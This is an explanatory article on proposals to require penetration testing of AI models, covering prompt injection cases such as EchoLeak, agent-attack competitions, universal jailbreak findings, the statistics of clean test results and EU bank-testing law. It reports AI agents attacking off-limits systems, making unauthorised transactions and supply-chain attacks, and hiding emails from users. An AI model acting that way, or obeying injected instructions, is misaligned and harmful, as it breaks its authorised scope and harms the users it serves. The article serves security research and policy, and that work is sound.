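# Mandatory penetration testing of AI models and defenders' access to models that can hack

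## What penetration testing an AI model means

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system. The owner and the testers agree on what may be attacked, the testers try to break in, and the owner repairs any weaknesses that let them in. In 2026 lawmakers, heads of AI companies and security researchers proposed legally requiring such tests of AI models, either before release or while people are using them. A second dispute is over who should have access to models that can hack. Some models can now find flaws in software and work out how to exploit them, which helps both people who defend networks and people who break into them.

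"Penetration testing of AI" can mean attacking the computers that run a model, attacking the model's behaviour in daily use, or testing the model's own ability to carry out attacks. A law that requires only one of these tests would achieve very little of what the other two would.

A simple example shows the differences. A company gives its staff an assistant built on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate text. The assistant reads incoming email, searches the employee's files and drafts replies.

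### From permission to retest

Before the company adds the assistant, an ordinary test of its mail system would follow the pattern that NIST, the US standards agency, set out in its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008). Security researchers still treat the guide as a foundation.

In the planning phase, before any attack, the company and the testers list which machines are in scope, by network address, and which are off limits. A payroll database, for example, may be too important to risk. The document, often called the rules of engagement, also sets the permitted techniques, the working hours, how testers must handle any data they collect, and what happens if they discover a real intruder. It authorises acts that company policy would otherwise forbid. If someone else owns part of the network, that owner usually has to consent in writing. *Vulnerability and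 penetration testing*, a piece of British government guidance, also requires explicit consent from software suppliers and requires testers to stop at once if they disrupt the service.

The next step is reconnaissance, which NIST calls "discovery". The testers scan for machines and services, gather employees' names from public sources, and compare the software they find with databases of known vulnerabilities, or security flaws. Then they attack. A scanner can only report that a vulnerability may exist, but a working exploit, a way of using the flaw, proves that it does. One exploit usually gives the testers only limited access, which they use to look for ways to gain more. For example, they might use a weak password to get into a forgotten server, find an administrator's credentials stored there, and use those to reach the managing director's mail.

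The testers write a report on how severe each weakness is, how easily an attacker could exploit it, and how to fix it. The company then fixes the weaknesses, and the testers test again to confirm that the fixes work.

NIST is frank about the limits. A test gives a snapshot of security on one date. Testers work to a timetable and attackers do not. Administrators sometimes tighten their settings for the duration and loosen them afterwards. Because a test is expensive and can knock out live systems, the guide thought that once a year might be enough. (European financial rules already require some banks to undergo a stricter kind, in which testers imitate the criminals known to threaten them.)

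### Three tests under one name

Once the company switches on the assistant, an infrastructure test would extend the ordinary test to the account the assistant uses to open mailboxes, the keys that connect it to the model, and the index of company documents it searches. It would also cover the weights, the file of numbers that training produced and that makes up the model, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. But if the company rents its model from a developer, the weights are on the developer's machines, which the company cannot authorise anyone to attack.

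All of this work is necessary, because a stolen administrator password compromises the assistant. But the assistant can leak mail even if its infrastructure is secure.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a real instance. Researchers at Aim Security found that they could extract confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant much like the one in the example, by sending an employee a single email that read like normal business correspondence. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it drew on the hostile email along with internal files, and its answer sent company data to an outside server without anyone clicking anything. Aim Security reported the flaw privately in early 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both made it public in June. Microsoft had no evidence that criminals had used the flaw.

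The company rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The paper also explains that such an attack is easy to overlook because receiving an email, retrieving a permitted document and writing an answer are all legitimate when a tester looks at them separately.

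A behaviour test checks whether an AI system is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which hostile instructions are hidden in material the system reads. The testers act as an outsider who can only send email. They plant instructions in messages and attachments, then watch whether the assistant discloses a file, forwards a thread or leaves a warning out of a summary. Because a language model's output varies, the same email may work on one run and fail on the next, so the testers repeat each attempt and count how often it works. The test covers only the assistant's conduct, so the assistant can pass even if the administrator's password is easy to guess.

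A capability test examines the model underneath the assistant, without the mailbox. Testers usually reduce the model's safeguards, because the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests would also hide what it can do. They give it tools and a practice network, then record whether it finds a vulnerability, writes a working exploit, or moves from one machine to another. The test measures how much the model could help somebody attack other people's networks, but it provides little information about the safety of the company's own mail. A model that failed every hacking exercise could still send out the payroll file in response to a polite email, because obeying that email takes no hacking skill.

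*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits of AI developers and makes similar distinctions. It lists misuse of a model (for cyberattacks, for instance), unintended behaviour, and theft of models or user data as separate risks, and warns against judging a whole organisation by examining only one component.

### How red teaming differs

AI developers more often use the term red teaming, which means playing the adversary to expose failures. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with red pieces for the enemy. The RAND Corporation used red for the Soviet side in Cold War simulations, and the US National Security Agency brought red teams to computer security in the 1980s.

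In their account, a red team also challenges the assumptions behind a system, starting before anyone builds it. For the email assistant, a red team might ask why the same program needs to read strangers' mail and confidential files in the same session. Penetration testers take that design as given and try to break it. AI red teaming also covers harmful output that involves no break-in, such as an answer that encourages self-harm.

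AI red teaming and traditional red teaming have developed separately. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compared 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on the traditional kind. None of the traditional papers recorded a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported scanning the surrounding software or agreeing on scope and rules beforehand, as professional testers do. The paper argues for merging the two fields because attackers target the weakest part of a system, regardless of which department is responsible for it. Others reply that AI systems differ in kind from ordinary software and need their own rules and reporting channels, and that adopting the old structure now would lock a young field into an unsuitable approach.

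EchoLeak is evidence for the merger, at least for deployed assistants. The attack depended both on how the model treated text and on the ordinary web software that displayed its answers, so a team that tested only one of them could have missed it.

Sinha and colleagues also point out that the last step of a penetration test is difficult for AI models because many of their weaknesses have no known fix, whereas a programmer can often close a conventional flaw with a small change to the code. For over a decade, researchers have studied images doctored to fool classifiers, but they have made little progress on making the classifiers robust. The company can block the email that worked and limit what the assistant may send out, but a successful retest then shows only that this email no longer works, and a different one might still work. Conventional security has a few problems like this, such as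 the Spectre flaws in processors, and manages them with layers of protection.

### When bad behaviour counts as a finding

If testers can make a chatbot say something odd in an afternoon, they need a rule for what belongs in the report. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) proposes that a penetration has occurred when an attacker with stated, realistic powers can induce behaviour that defeats one of the system's objectives. Testers must therefore write down the objective before they begin, in a form that a test can show was violated. For example, they could write "The assistant never sends an internal document to an outside address without the employee's approval" instead of "The assistant should be trustworthy", which is too vague to test.

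Applied to the email assistant, the rule sorts results that a looser report would lump together:

- A stranger's email repeatedly gets the assistant to send out a contract. That is a confirmed penetration.
- The same email works only where an employee has turned on automatic replies, which makes the penetration conditional.
- An email makes the assistant write its summaries in rhyme. The assistant is open to influence, but nobody has lost anything.
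- The assistant misreads an invoice with no attacker involved. This is a quality problem and belongs with another team.

A fifth possible result is that the testers achieve nothing, which shows only that the scenarios they tried failed. For a confirmed case, the paper recommends reporting the number of trials, the success rate, the model version, the permissions in force, the damage and the remedy.

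This keeps trivial results from inflating a report, and it would give a regulator something to compare across companies. But much depends on whoever writes the objectives. If a company forgets to list "do not hide warnings from the employee", it will not get a penetration finding when the assistant hides one. The rhyming summaries would also need reassessing once the assistant gains permission to make payments, because a stranger could then use the same opening that changed its style to move money.

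### What a clean result is worth

Suppose the testers send the assistant 300 hostile emails and every one fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent of one another, the chance that *n* of them all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would be only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug researchers use it to bound the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial has had. For 300 emails the bound is 3/300, or 1%. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot rule out 1%. At that rate, an assistant would fail on about 100 of 10,000 hostile emails, and an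 attacker who sends 100 independent emails would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures in 10,000 hostile inputs, at that bound | Chance that a system failing once in 1,000 gives this clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | practically nil |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same arithmetic to argue against both dismissing clean results and relying on them too much. Clean results are real evidence about common failures, because a system that fails 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 trials without failing. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 attempts, the same standard requires nearly 30,000 trials, but the largest set of test prompts Kaur examined had 2,100.

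This calculation assumes that the emails are independent, but testers tend to write a few dozen hostile emails and vary the wording. If the 300 emails fall into 12 families of 25, and results within a family are slightly correlated (a coefficient of 0.1), Kaur's correction divides the sample size by 3.4. The 300 emails then count as about 88 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 3.4%.

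The calculation fits a skilled attacker even less well, because each new email depends on how the assistant answered the last. Kaur therefore counts an attacker's whole campaign as a single trial, however many messages it contains. If three experts send 100 messages each and none succeeds, they have run only three trials, and the upper bound on the chance that a similar campaign succeeds is 63%.

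An expert campaign can still be worth more per trial than emails sent in bulk, if the team has shown that it reliably breaks weak systems and seldom breaks strong ones. In Kaur's illustration, a team defeats 90% of weak systems and 10% of acceptable ones, so a single failure by that team cuts the odds that a system is weak by a factor of nine. Testing firms should therefore be asked how often they succeed against systems known to be vulnerable. Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports such a figure.

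Real attackers also do not choose their emails from the test set. They look for whatever the testers left out and send it repeatedly. A bound on the failure rate for the test emails therefore does not bound the rate in use, unless someone can show that the two sets of emails are similar. In NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* (2026), a testing manager at the security firm describes a chatbot that had passed its tests against known attacks. Two days after launch, a user got round its rules with a variation that the tests did not contain. The firm sells this kind of testing and the story names no client, so it is little more than an illustration of this problem.

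Any bound that the 300 emails still support applies only to the system that was tested. It no longer holds once the developer replaces the model or the company lets the assistant read calendars as well as mail. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that findings state the conditions under which they hold and expire when those conditions change. NIST's annual test was designed for systems that change more slowly.

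### Why one model serves attacker and defender

*CHECK penetration testing*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, defines penetration testing as work in which testers use the same tools and techniques as an adversary. Reconnaissance and exploit writing are the same work whether a tester or an attacker does them. A tester has a signed agreement beforehand and delivers a report afterwards, but neither is visible in the technical work itself.

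A model that can hack is "dual-use", meaning that it is useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. If it can read a mail server's code, find a vulnerability and demonstrate an exploit, it shows the company's engineers that the code needs fixing, and often where. Until they have fixed it and every customer has installed the fix, an attacker could use the same demonstration to break in. NIST recognised this problem with written test results in 2008, when it advised organisations to keep them secure because an adversary could use them as a roadmap.

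A developer cannot easily block the harmful uses of a model's hacking ability while keeping the legitimate ones. Training a model to refuse to write exploits also denies them to testers, who need them to prove that a flaw is real. An attacker's request often looks the same as a tester's, and the model has no access to the contract that makes the tester's request lawful.

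## What attack tests of deployed AI systems have found

Attackers got through in two large public competitions and in every safeguard test that the British government has reported. That alone is a weak argument for making such tests compulsory, because if every system fails, a regulator learns little from one more failure. How much the systems differ and what developers do with the findings matter more.

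### Two competitions in attacking agents

An agent is a model that can act through software tools, such as an email assistant that searches files and sends replies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a month-long competition in spring 2025 to make agents misbehave. Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI systems, ran the competition online with sponsorship from the UK government and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes.

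Attackers targeted 22 models, most of them commercial, in 44 simulated jobs. The tools and data were mock-ups, so the attacks could not do real damage. In one job, the agent handled medical records, and the attacker tried to see another patient's records. An attack succeeded if the agent broke a policy set for that job. AI judges made the first decision, and government experts reviewed appeals.

Contestants succeeded in more than 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts, or roughly 3.4%. The paper reports higher success rates because it divides successes by user sessions, which can each contain several attempts. By that measure, the success rate was 5.7% for attackers who talked to the agent directly and 27.1% for those who used hidden instructions, as in EchoLeak. The gap was wider when the goal was to make the agent take a forbidden action, at 4.2% against 36.8%.

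Gray Swan then ran 4,700 of the successful attacks against 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. Models broke policy in 20% to 60% of jobs when given one attack per job, and most did so in nearly all jobs when given ten. An attacker who reuses attacks that have worked before therefore succeeds far more often than the 3.4% rate implies.

Gray Swan held a narrower contest for newer models, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* It allowed only hidden instructions, and success was harder because in most scenarios the agent had to carry out the harmful action without giving the user any sign of it. For example, an agent asked to check for urgent mail might mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

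Over three weeks, 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempted attacks on 13 models, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate was 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants successfully attacked Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini in all 37.

This 3.2% and the earlier 27.1% have different denominators and definitions of success, so they do not show that agents became eight times safer.

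Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message, because contestants could read the agent's whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers seldom have. But the rates are averages over all contestants, and a few skilled ones had a disproportionate influence on the results. A company attacked by someone that skilled could do worse than the average. Successes kept arriving at a roughly steady pace until the end, with no sign that contestants were running out of them, although some were reusing attacks that had already worked.

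### The British government's safeguard tests

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body founded in 2023, mostly tests models' safeguards, though it also runs capability tests. Its staff pose as attackers and try to get a model's help with things its developer forbids, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a network. A jailbreak is an input that gets past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across a range of forbidden requests, so an attacker needs to find only one.

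UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

Because the success rate is always high eventually, UK AISI reports how long an expert needed to break each system. It compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. The earlier one took 10 minutes to break using a flaw that was already public, while the later one took more than seven hours and required a new attack. UK AISI attributes the difference to extra layers of monitoring, better safety training and faster repair of universal jailbreaks. It does not name the systems, so they may not be successive versions of one product. Other recent systems still fell to basic jailbreaks, and a system that was well defended on biology was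 often much weaker on other topics.

Cyberattacks are one of the areas where safeguards are weaker. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-5.5, a document about the new model's tests, that it took UK AISI six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, describes several rounds of testing on the next generation. UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours.

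OpenAI also says that the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model of that generation, block about ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than earlier ones. The hours UK AISI's experts needed did not increase comparably. Those hours may understate the progress, because UK AISI could see the safety monitor's reasoning, the policy's exact wording and the filters' live verdicts. A criminal would have none of these and would probably need longer.

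Expert hours may also become a poor measure of how hard a system is to jailbreak. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### How much newer models have improved

Several measures allow a comparison between an older system and a newer one. Two of them cover GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI published one in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) and the other in a separate account of the model's safeguards.

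| Measure | Older system | Newer system | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert time to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | UK AISI |
| Score for resisting known prompt injections in search and tool use (maximum 1) | 0.42 (GPT-5.1) | 0.91 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | OpenAI |
| Share of previously successful prompt injections that worked on the model | 45% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 16% (Gemini 3 Pro) | Dziemian and colleagues |
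| Chance that at least one of 15 attempts in a scenario succeeds, using Gray Swan's collected attacks | 27.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 8.5% (GPT-6 Astra) | OpenAI |
| Share of requests refused in cyber jailbreak tests | 59% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 91.5% (GPT-6 Astra) | OpenAI |

The improvement is real but smaller than the tests suggest. In the Gemini comparison, contestants had written some of the attacks to target the older model. OpenAI also says it built its fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to do worse on them.

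Fixed tests also become less useful as models improve. GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score on one of OpenAI's older sets of known prompt injections. But in 27% of cases, at least one of 15 attempts from Gray Swan's collection still succeeded against the same model. OpenAI has since retired the older set because recent models pass it so easily. If a law named a particular test, that test would soon become too easy as well.

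### Whether the repairs hold

Developers fix the problems that testers report. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent over 700,000 hours of processor time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. The best one it found let an attacker complete 10% of the tasks in a standard set of hacking exercises. After OpenAI changed the safeguards, an attacker using the same jailbreak could complete none. Four private testing organisations also tested the model for more than a month, and OpenAI says that before launch it dealt with everything they found. OpenAI also reproduced UK AISI's jailbreaks and took measures against each one.

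UK AISI nonetheless expects further testing to find similar jailbreaks, as every round so far has. Several rounds of testing have now provided evidence of the difficulty that Sinha and colleagues raised about retesting.

Sometimes outside testers can't confirm that a company has fixed even the specific attack they found. After UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them and sent a new version for retesting, but a configuration error in that version prevented the institute from checking whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI's other outside testers did confirm that the launch version blocked the serious cyber jailbreaks they had verified. This release would have satisfied a rule that required only a test, but not one that required a successful retest before release.

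A retest can also mislead if it repeats an attack too few times. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models, the attacks did not always work again. Even for the Claude and GPT models, they gave the repeat success rate only as 50% or more. If an old attack works half the time, a retest that tries it once has a 50% chance of making an unrepaired system look repaired. Ten failures in a row would be much better evidence of a repair, since they would happen on an unrepaired system only about once in a thousand retests.

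The results are more encouraging over a longer period. OpenAI now tests each new model against jailbreaks from earlier testing, and Gray Swan gives developers the attacks that worked on their models so that they can use them in training. Even so, the attacks behind the 8.5% figure for GPT-6 Astra date from April 2026 or before, at least four months before its release. Developers can make old attacks much less likely to work without eliminating them. They can't do even this for open-weight models, because anyone can download them and the developer no longer controls the copies.

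### What outsiders find that developers miss

Evidence from OpenAI's models weighs against relying on developers' own staff instead of requiring outside testing by law. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 although OpenAI had searched for them on an enormous scale. UK AISI had privileged access, but OpenAI's staff had at least as much, so access cannot explain why the company missed them. OpenAI published figures only for its best automated attack, however, so its staff may have found others. UK AISI also reports finding dozens of vulnerabilities while testing biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic.

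In-house tests have a particular weakness when the developer trains its model against its own attacker. OpenAI uses an AI attacker called GPT-Red for both training and testing. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's hidden-instruction attacks. If the remaining 0.21% were spread evenly, 15 independent attempts would have about a 3% chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.9979¹⁵ ≈ 0.031.

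Gray Swan's attacks on Astra had a success rate of 8.5%, which was higher than GPT-Red's. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-Red had the higher rate. Its 3.77% success rate per attempt implies about 44% over 15 attempts, compared with 27% for Gray Swan's attacks. One would expect this pattern if Astra had learned to resist GPT-Red, which it trained against, better than it resists other attackers. The evidence is only suggestive, because the two tests use different scenarios.

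Outside testing has also found misbehaviour that a developer's own test did not, even when nobody was attacking the model. In one OpenAI test, models were given a difficult hacking exercise with off-limits systems nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked those systems 55.4% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI cautioned that Astra might behave differently in other settings. Twenty-five days after Astra's launch, UK AISI reported that in its simulations the model carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models.

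But a test without privileged access can miss jailbreaks that a test with it finds. The research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four models with a toolkit that recombines known jailbreak techniques (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. It found none for GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one with the toolkit would probably cost an attacker more than $14,000. UK AISI, which had privileged access and used its own definition, had already found universal jailbreaks in every round of its testing. Both results can be correct, but a customer who saw only FAR.AI's would have underestimated what experts could do.

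Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for outside audits, which rise as auditors get more access to confidential information and rely less on the company's word. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. Most outside assessments still use only public information and products. When developers grant more access, they can influence the timing and scope of the assessment and what gets published. For example, much of what the public knows about UK AISI's tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 comes from summaries written by OpenAI. A legal duty to commission an independent test would leave the company in control of all this unless the law also specified who chooses the tester, what the tester may see and who publishes the result.

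### Testing without a certificate

The most serious objection to compulsory testing is that a pass cannot show what the public would think it shows. Prompt injection has no complete fix, because a language model reads its user's request and a stranger's email as the same kind of text and must infer which instructions to follow. Dziemian and colleagues found one family of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on nine models, which suggests a general weakness in how developers train such models. OpenAI calls jailbreaks "endemic" to AI models. Even if no attack succeeds in a test, the rule of three gives only an upper limit on the system's failure rate. On this view, an official pass could make people less safe by persuading them to give an assistant access they would otherwise have withheld.

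The lack of a complete fix is a good argument against certificates but a poor one against measurement, because systems differ widely and buyers cannot guess the differences. UK AISI found that general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. In FAR.AI's test, an attacker could develop a jailbreak for xAI's Grok 4.5 that worked in every field for $58, and could break Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300. FAR.AI says that known defences, already in use at other developers, would stop every weakness it found, so developers should use them even if they are only partial fixes.

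Testing also shows which limits on use are worth having. OpenAI put its models in mock workplaces full of ambiguous instructions, with and without a policy telling them when to stop and ask for approval. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. It cut GPT-6 Astra's rate from 6.8% to 4.3%, but Astra leaked data about as often with the policy (4.5%) as without it (4.3%). A company using Astra for email would therefore have reason to block outgoing attachments in the mail software rather than rely on the model to ask first. Dziemian and colleagues recommend this kind of design, in which the surrounding system restricts what an agent can do and keeps untrusted text away from its decisions.

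These comparisons can separate strong systems from weak ones, but they can't rank them precisely, because the results depend on the attacks used. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last in the 2026 competition, but when Dziemian and colleagues ran one fixed set of attacks against every model, Alibaba's Qwen3 VL and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier did worse. Claude Opus 4.5 came first both times.

The tests also don't show how much a legal duty to test would improve security. The developers of the best-defended models invest heavily in defences and also invite outsiders to attack their models, and nobody has separated the effect of the testing from the effect of the spending. Gains are most likely at the developers that now do the least, because an attacker refused by one model can try another.

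A minimum standard would be enough to start with for those developers. FAR.AI suggests that governments use one when they buy AI systems, and Brundage and colleagues also want audit requirements in public purchasing. A purchasing department could then turn down a model that costs $58 to break, and no one would have to prove or declare that any system is safe.

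## European laws that already require attack tests

Large banks in Britain and the European Union already have to let hired testers attack their live systems. Afterwards, a bank receives a list of weaknesses rather than a certificate of security, and a supervisor checks that it repairs them. The EU's AI Act (2024) also requires some developers to attack their own models, but it lets them decide most of what the banking rules prescribe, including who carries out the attacks.

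### How bank testing became law

The Bank of England and Britain's other financial regulators have run a testing scheme called CBEST since 2014. It uses threat-led penetration tests, in which testers imitate the criminals or foreign governments known to threaten a firm. An ordinary penetration test often examines one system, but threat-led testers may also trick staff, move between systems and try to stay hidden. The test therefore shows both whether an intruder can get in and whether the firm's security team notices.

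CBEST rests on the regulators' general authority over financial firms. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a firm undergoes a test when the regulators choose it as part of routine supervision, when it volunteers, or after an incident, to check that its repairs worked.

In 2018 the European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, which national authorities could choose to adopt. The EU then made such tests compulsory through the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a law on financial firms' computer security that has applied since 17 January 2025. The ECB's *Adopting TIBER-EU will help fulfil DORA requirements* (2024) presents TIBER-EU as a way to meet the testing requirement. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which copies TIBER-EU's method, process and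 structure. Authorities and testers therefore had years of practice with the method before it became law.

### One test from notification to repair

DORA requires attack tests by default for banks whose failure could endanger the financial system, clearing houses, the largest exchanges and insurers, and payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the past two years. A DORA authority can excuse a firm whose risks do not justify a test, and it can add others. In the Netherlands, the central bank (DNB) identifies the firms and formally instructs them to test, according to its *Threat Led Penetration Testing (TLPT)*.

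Article 26 of DORA, reproduced in Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*, requires an attack test at least every three years, though the authority may ask for a longer or shorter interval. Ordinary tests continue in between, at least once a year for critical systems and again after major changes or incidents, according to *DORA*, guidance from Austria's financial regulator, the FMA.

Within three months of the authority's letter, the bank appoints someone to lead the test and gives it a code name. Within six months of the letter, the bank's board approves a document setting out which critical functions the testers will attack, and the authority must approve it too. A small "control team" of senior staff manages the test. Nobody else at the bank except the board is supposed to know about it, especially the security staff, because they would be more alert than usual and do better than they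 normally would.

The bank also hires a threat intelligence provider, which must be an outside company. Over about four weeks, the provider studies who might attack the bank and what they could find out about it, then proposes scenarios. The leader of the control team picks at least three. One may be based on a threat that does not exist yet, but the others must imitate known attackers.

An outside testing team must have a manager with five years' experience, at least two testers with two years each, five references, and insurance against negligence. The bank chooses and pays the team, but it cannot sign the contract if the authority finds the testers unqualified. With the authority's approval, some firms can use their own staff for two tests out of three. DORA does not allow this for the large banks that the European Central Bank supervises directly.

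The testers attack live systems for at least 12 weeks and report to the control team and the authority every week. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a login to an internal network, so that they can test the inner defences. If security staff detect them, the control team proposes a way to continue in secret, which the authority has to approve. The control team's leader can suspend the test if it threatens the bank's data or services.

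The security staff learn that the attack was a test only after it ends. The testers have four weeks to write their report. The security staff write their own, and within ten weeks both sides replay the attack step by step. The authority checks both reports. The bank then has eight weeks to submit a summary and a repair plan. For each weakness, the plan must give the root cause, the proposed fix, the people responsible and the risk of leaving it unfixed.

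The process takes about 60 weeks, plus the time the authority needs for its approvals, if scoping takes six months, the attack lasts 12 weeks and each report takes the full time allowed. British tests average nine to 12 months, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*.

After the test, the authority issues an attestation that it followed the rules, so that authorities in other EU countries can accept it instead of ordering their own. A bank can receive the attestation even if the testers broke in. The Bank of England likewise describes CBEST as "not a pass/fail test". British regulators track the repairs for six to 12 months or longer, and the firm must confirm when it has completed each one. A bank faces no penalty for a bad result, but if it refuses to test or neglects the repairs, its supervisor can use the same powers as for any other breach, which under DORA include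 orders and penalties.

CBEST also has protections against firms that try to improve their results unfairly. The regulators supply contract clauses that entitle them to see the testers' drafts as well as the final reports. Testers must tell the regulator if they suspect that a firm has kept a vulnerable system out of scope, warned its security staff or pressed for a more positive report. The firm must also report testers who manipulate the process.

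### What the tests find and what they cost

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests, in which the attackers used 469 tactics successfully, or about 36 per test. Many of the weaknesses were basic. Firms had unpatched machines, staff kept passwords in spreadsheets, and helpdesks did little or nothing to check who was calling. Some firms' monitoring was too poor to detect the attack early.

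These are some of the most closely supervised companies in Britain, and the scheme was in its second decade. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST Thematic* (2023) had already said that its findings "again" showed the importance of basic security. The repeated findings could mean that the tests change little, but they could also arise because each year's tests cover different firms and testers look for the easiest way in. A firm that has fixed nearly all its weak passwords can still be breached through the last one. The regulators do not publish results for individual firms or a comparison with untested ones, so outsiders cannot tell whether repairs last or whether tested banks suffer fewer break-ins.

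The regulators warn that quick repairs often leave the underlying weakness in place, and they want firms to check that a fix has reduced the risk. They are also pressing firms to change testing companies between tests, partly because testers use different methods, and will question firms that don't.

There is stronger evidence that attack tests reveal problems a firm would not report about itself. In the same assessments, firms scored their own handling of threat intelligence, and the scores beat the targets in every area. Handling threat intelligence is a different skill from keeping intruders out, but a regulator who saw only those scores would not have learned about the passwords in spreadsheets.

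Public estimates of what a DORA test costs come from companies with services to sell. Securify's *The CISO's guide to Threat-Led Penetration Testing* puts it at €100,000 to €150,000, while SureCloud's *DORA Threat-Led Penetration Testing* gives £200,000 or more, compared with £10,000 to £50,000 for most ordinary tests. Even the higher figure is small for a bank that could endanger the financial system, and it would be small for a leading AI developer. Expense is therefore a weak objection to requiring similar tests for the largest models, and the shortage of qualified testers is a stronger one.

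### AI in the testers' own work

The companies that carry out these tests increasingly use AI. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves*, reports on a November study by CREST, the industry body to which all CBEST testing companies must belong. Of the 26 providers of threat-led tests that CREST surveyed, 81% used AI for more than experiments, most often to write reports and assess results, and 65% expected AI to support at least 40% of their tasks within a year.

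Test providers seldom let AI attack by itself. None of the eleven providers of regulated tests that answered this question allowed AI to run tests autonomously, though one provider of commercial tests did. Among all respondents, 62% thought that autonomous actions clearly required the client's explicit approval, and 92% thought the same about sending client data to an outside AI service.

This caution makes the tests less realistic. A tester's AI agent may have to wait for a human to approve its next step, which a criminal's agent would not do. The wait gives the bank's security staff more time to respond than they would have in a real attack. CREST recommends that testers record such changes to the test conditions and consider how they affect the conclusions. Of the providers that use AI to imitate particular attackers, 86% said it had made the imitation more accurate, but they were judging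 their own product, and the sample is small.

CREST has started to accredit this use of AI. *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (Poireault, 2026) describes an optional addition to CREST's penetration-testing standard, launched on 28 July 2026. Assessors check how a company controls the AI it uses, and CREST can discipline accredited companies that break the rules. No company had the accreditation at launch, but Security Arsenal, a security firm, has since reported that a first group of companies has received it.

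This accreditation covers the use of AI in testing. CREST lists a standard for testing AI itself only as "coming soon", along with one for using AI in threat-led tests. If a law required accredited testers for AI models today, there would be no equivalent of the CBEST register to choose them from.

### The duty to attack the largest models

The AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. A general-purpose model, such as GPT-6 Astra, can perform many kinds of task, while a system is a product built on a model, such as an email assistant.

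Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that they could cause serious harm across the EU. Any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is presumed to pose this risk. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold. The Act exempts open-weight models from some other requirements, but not from this article.

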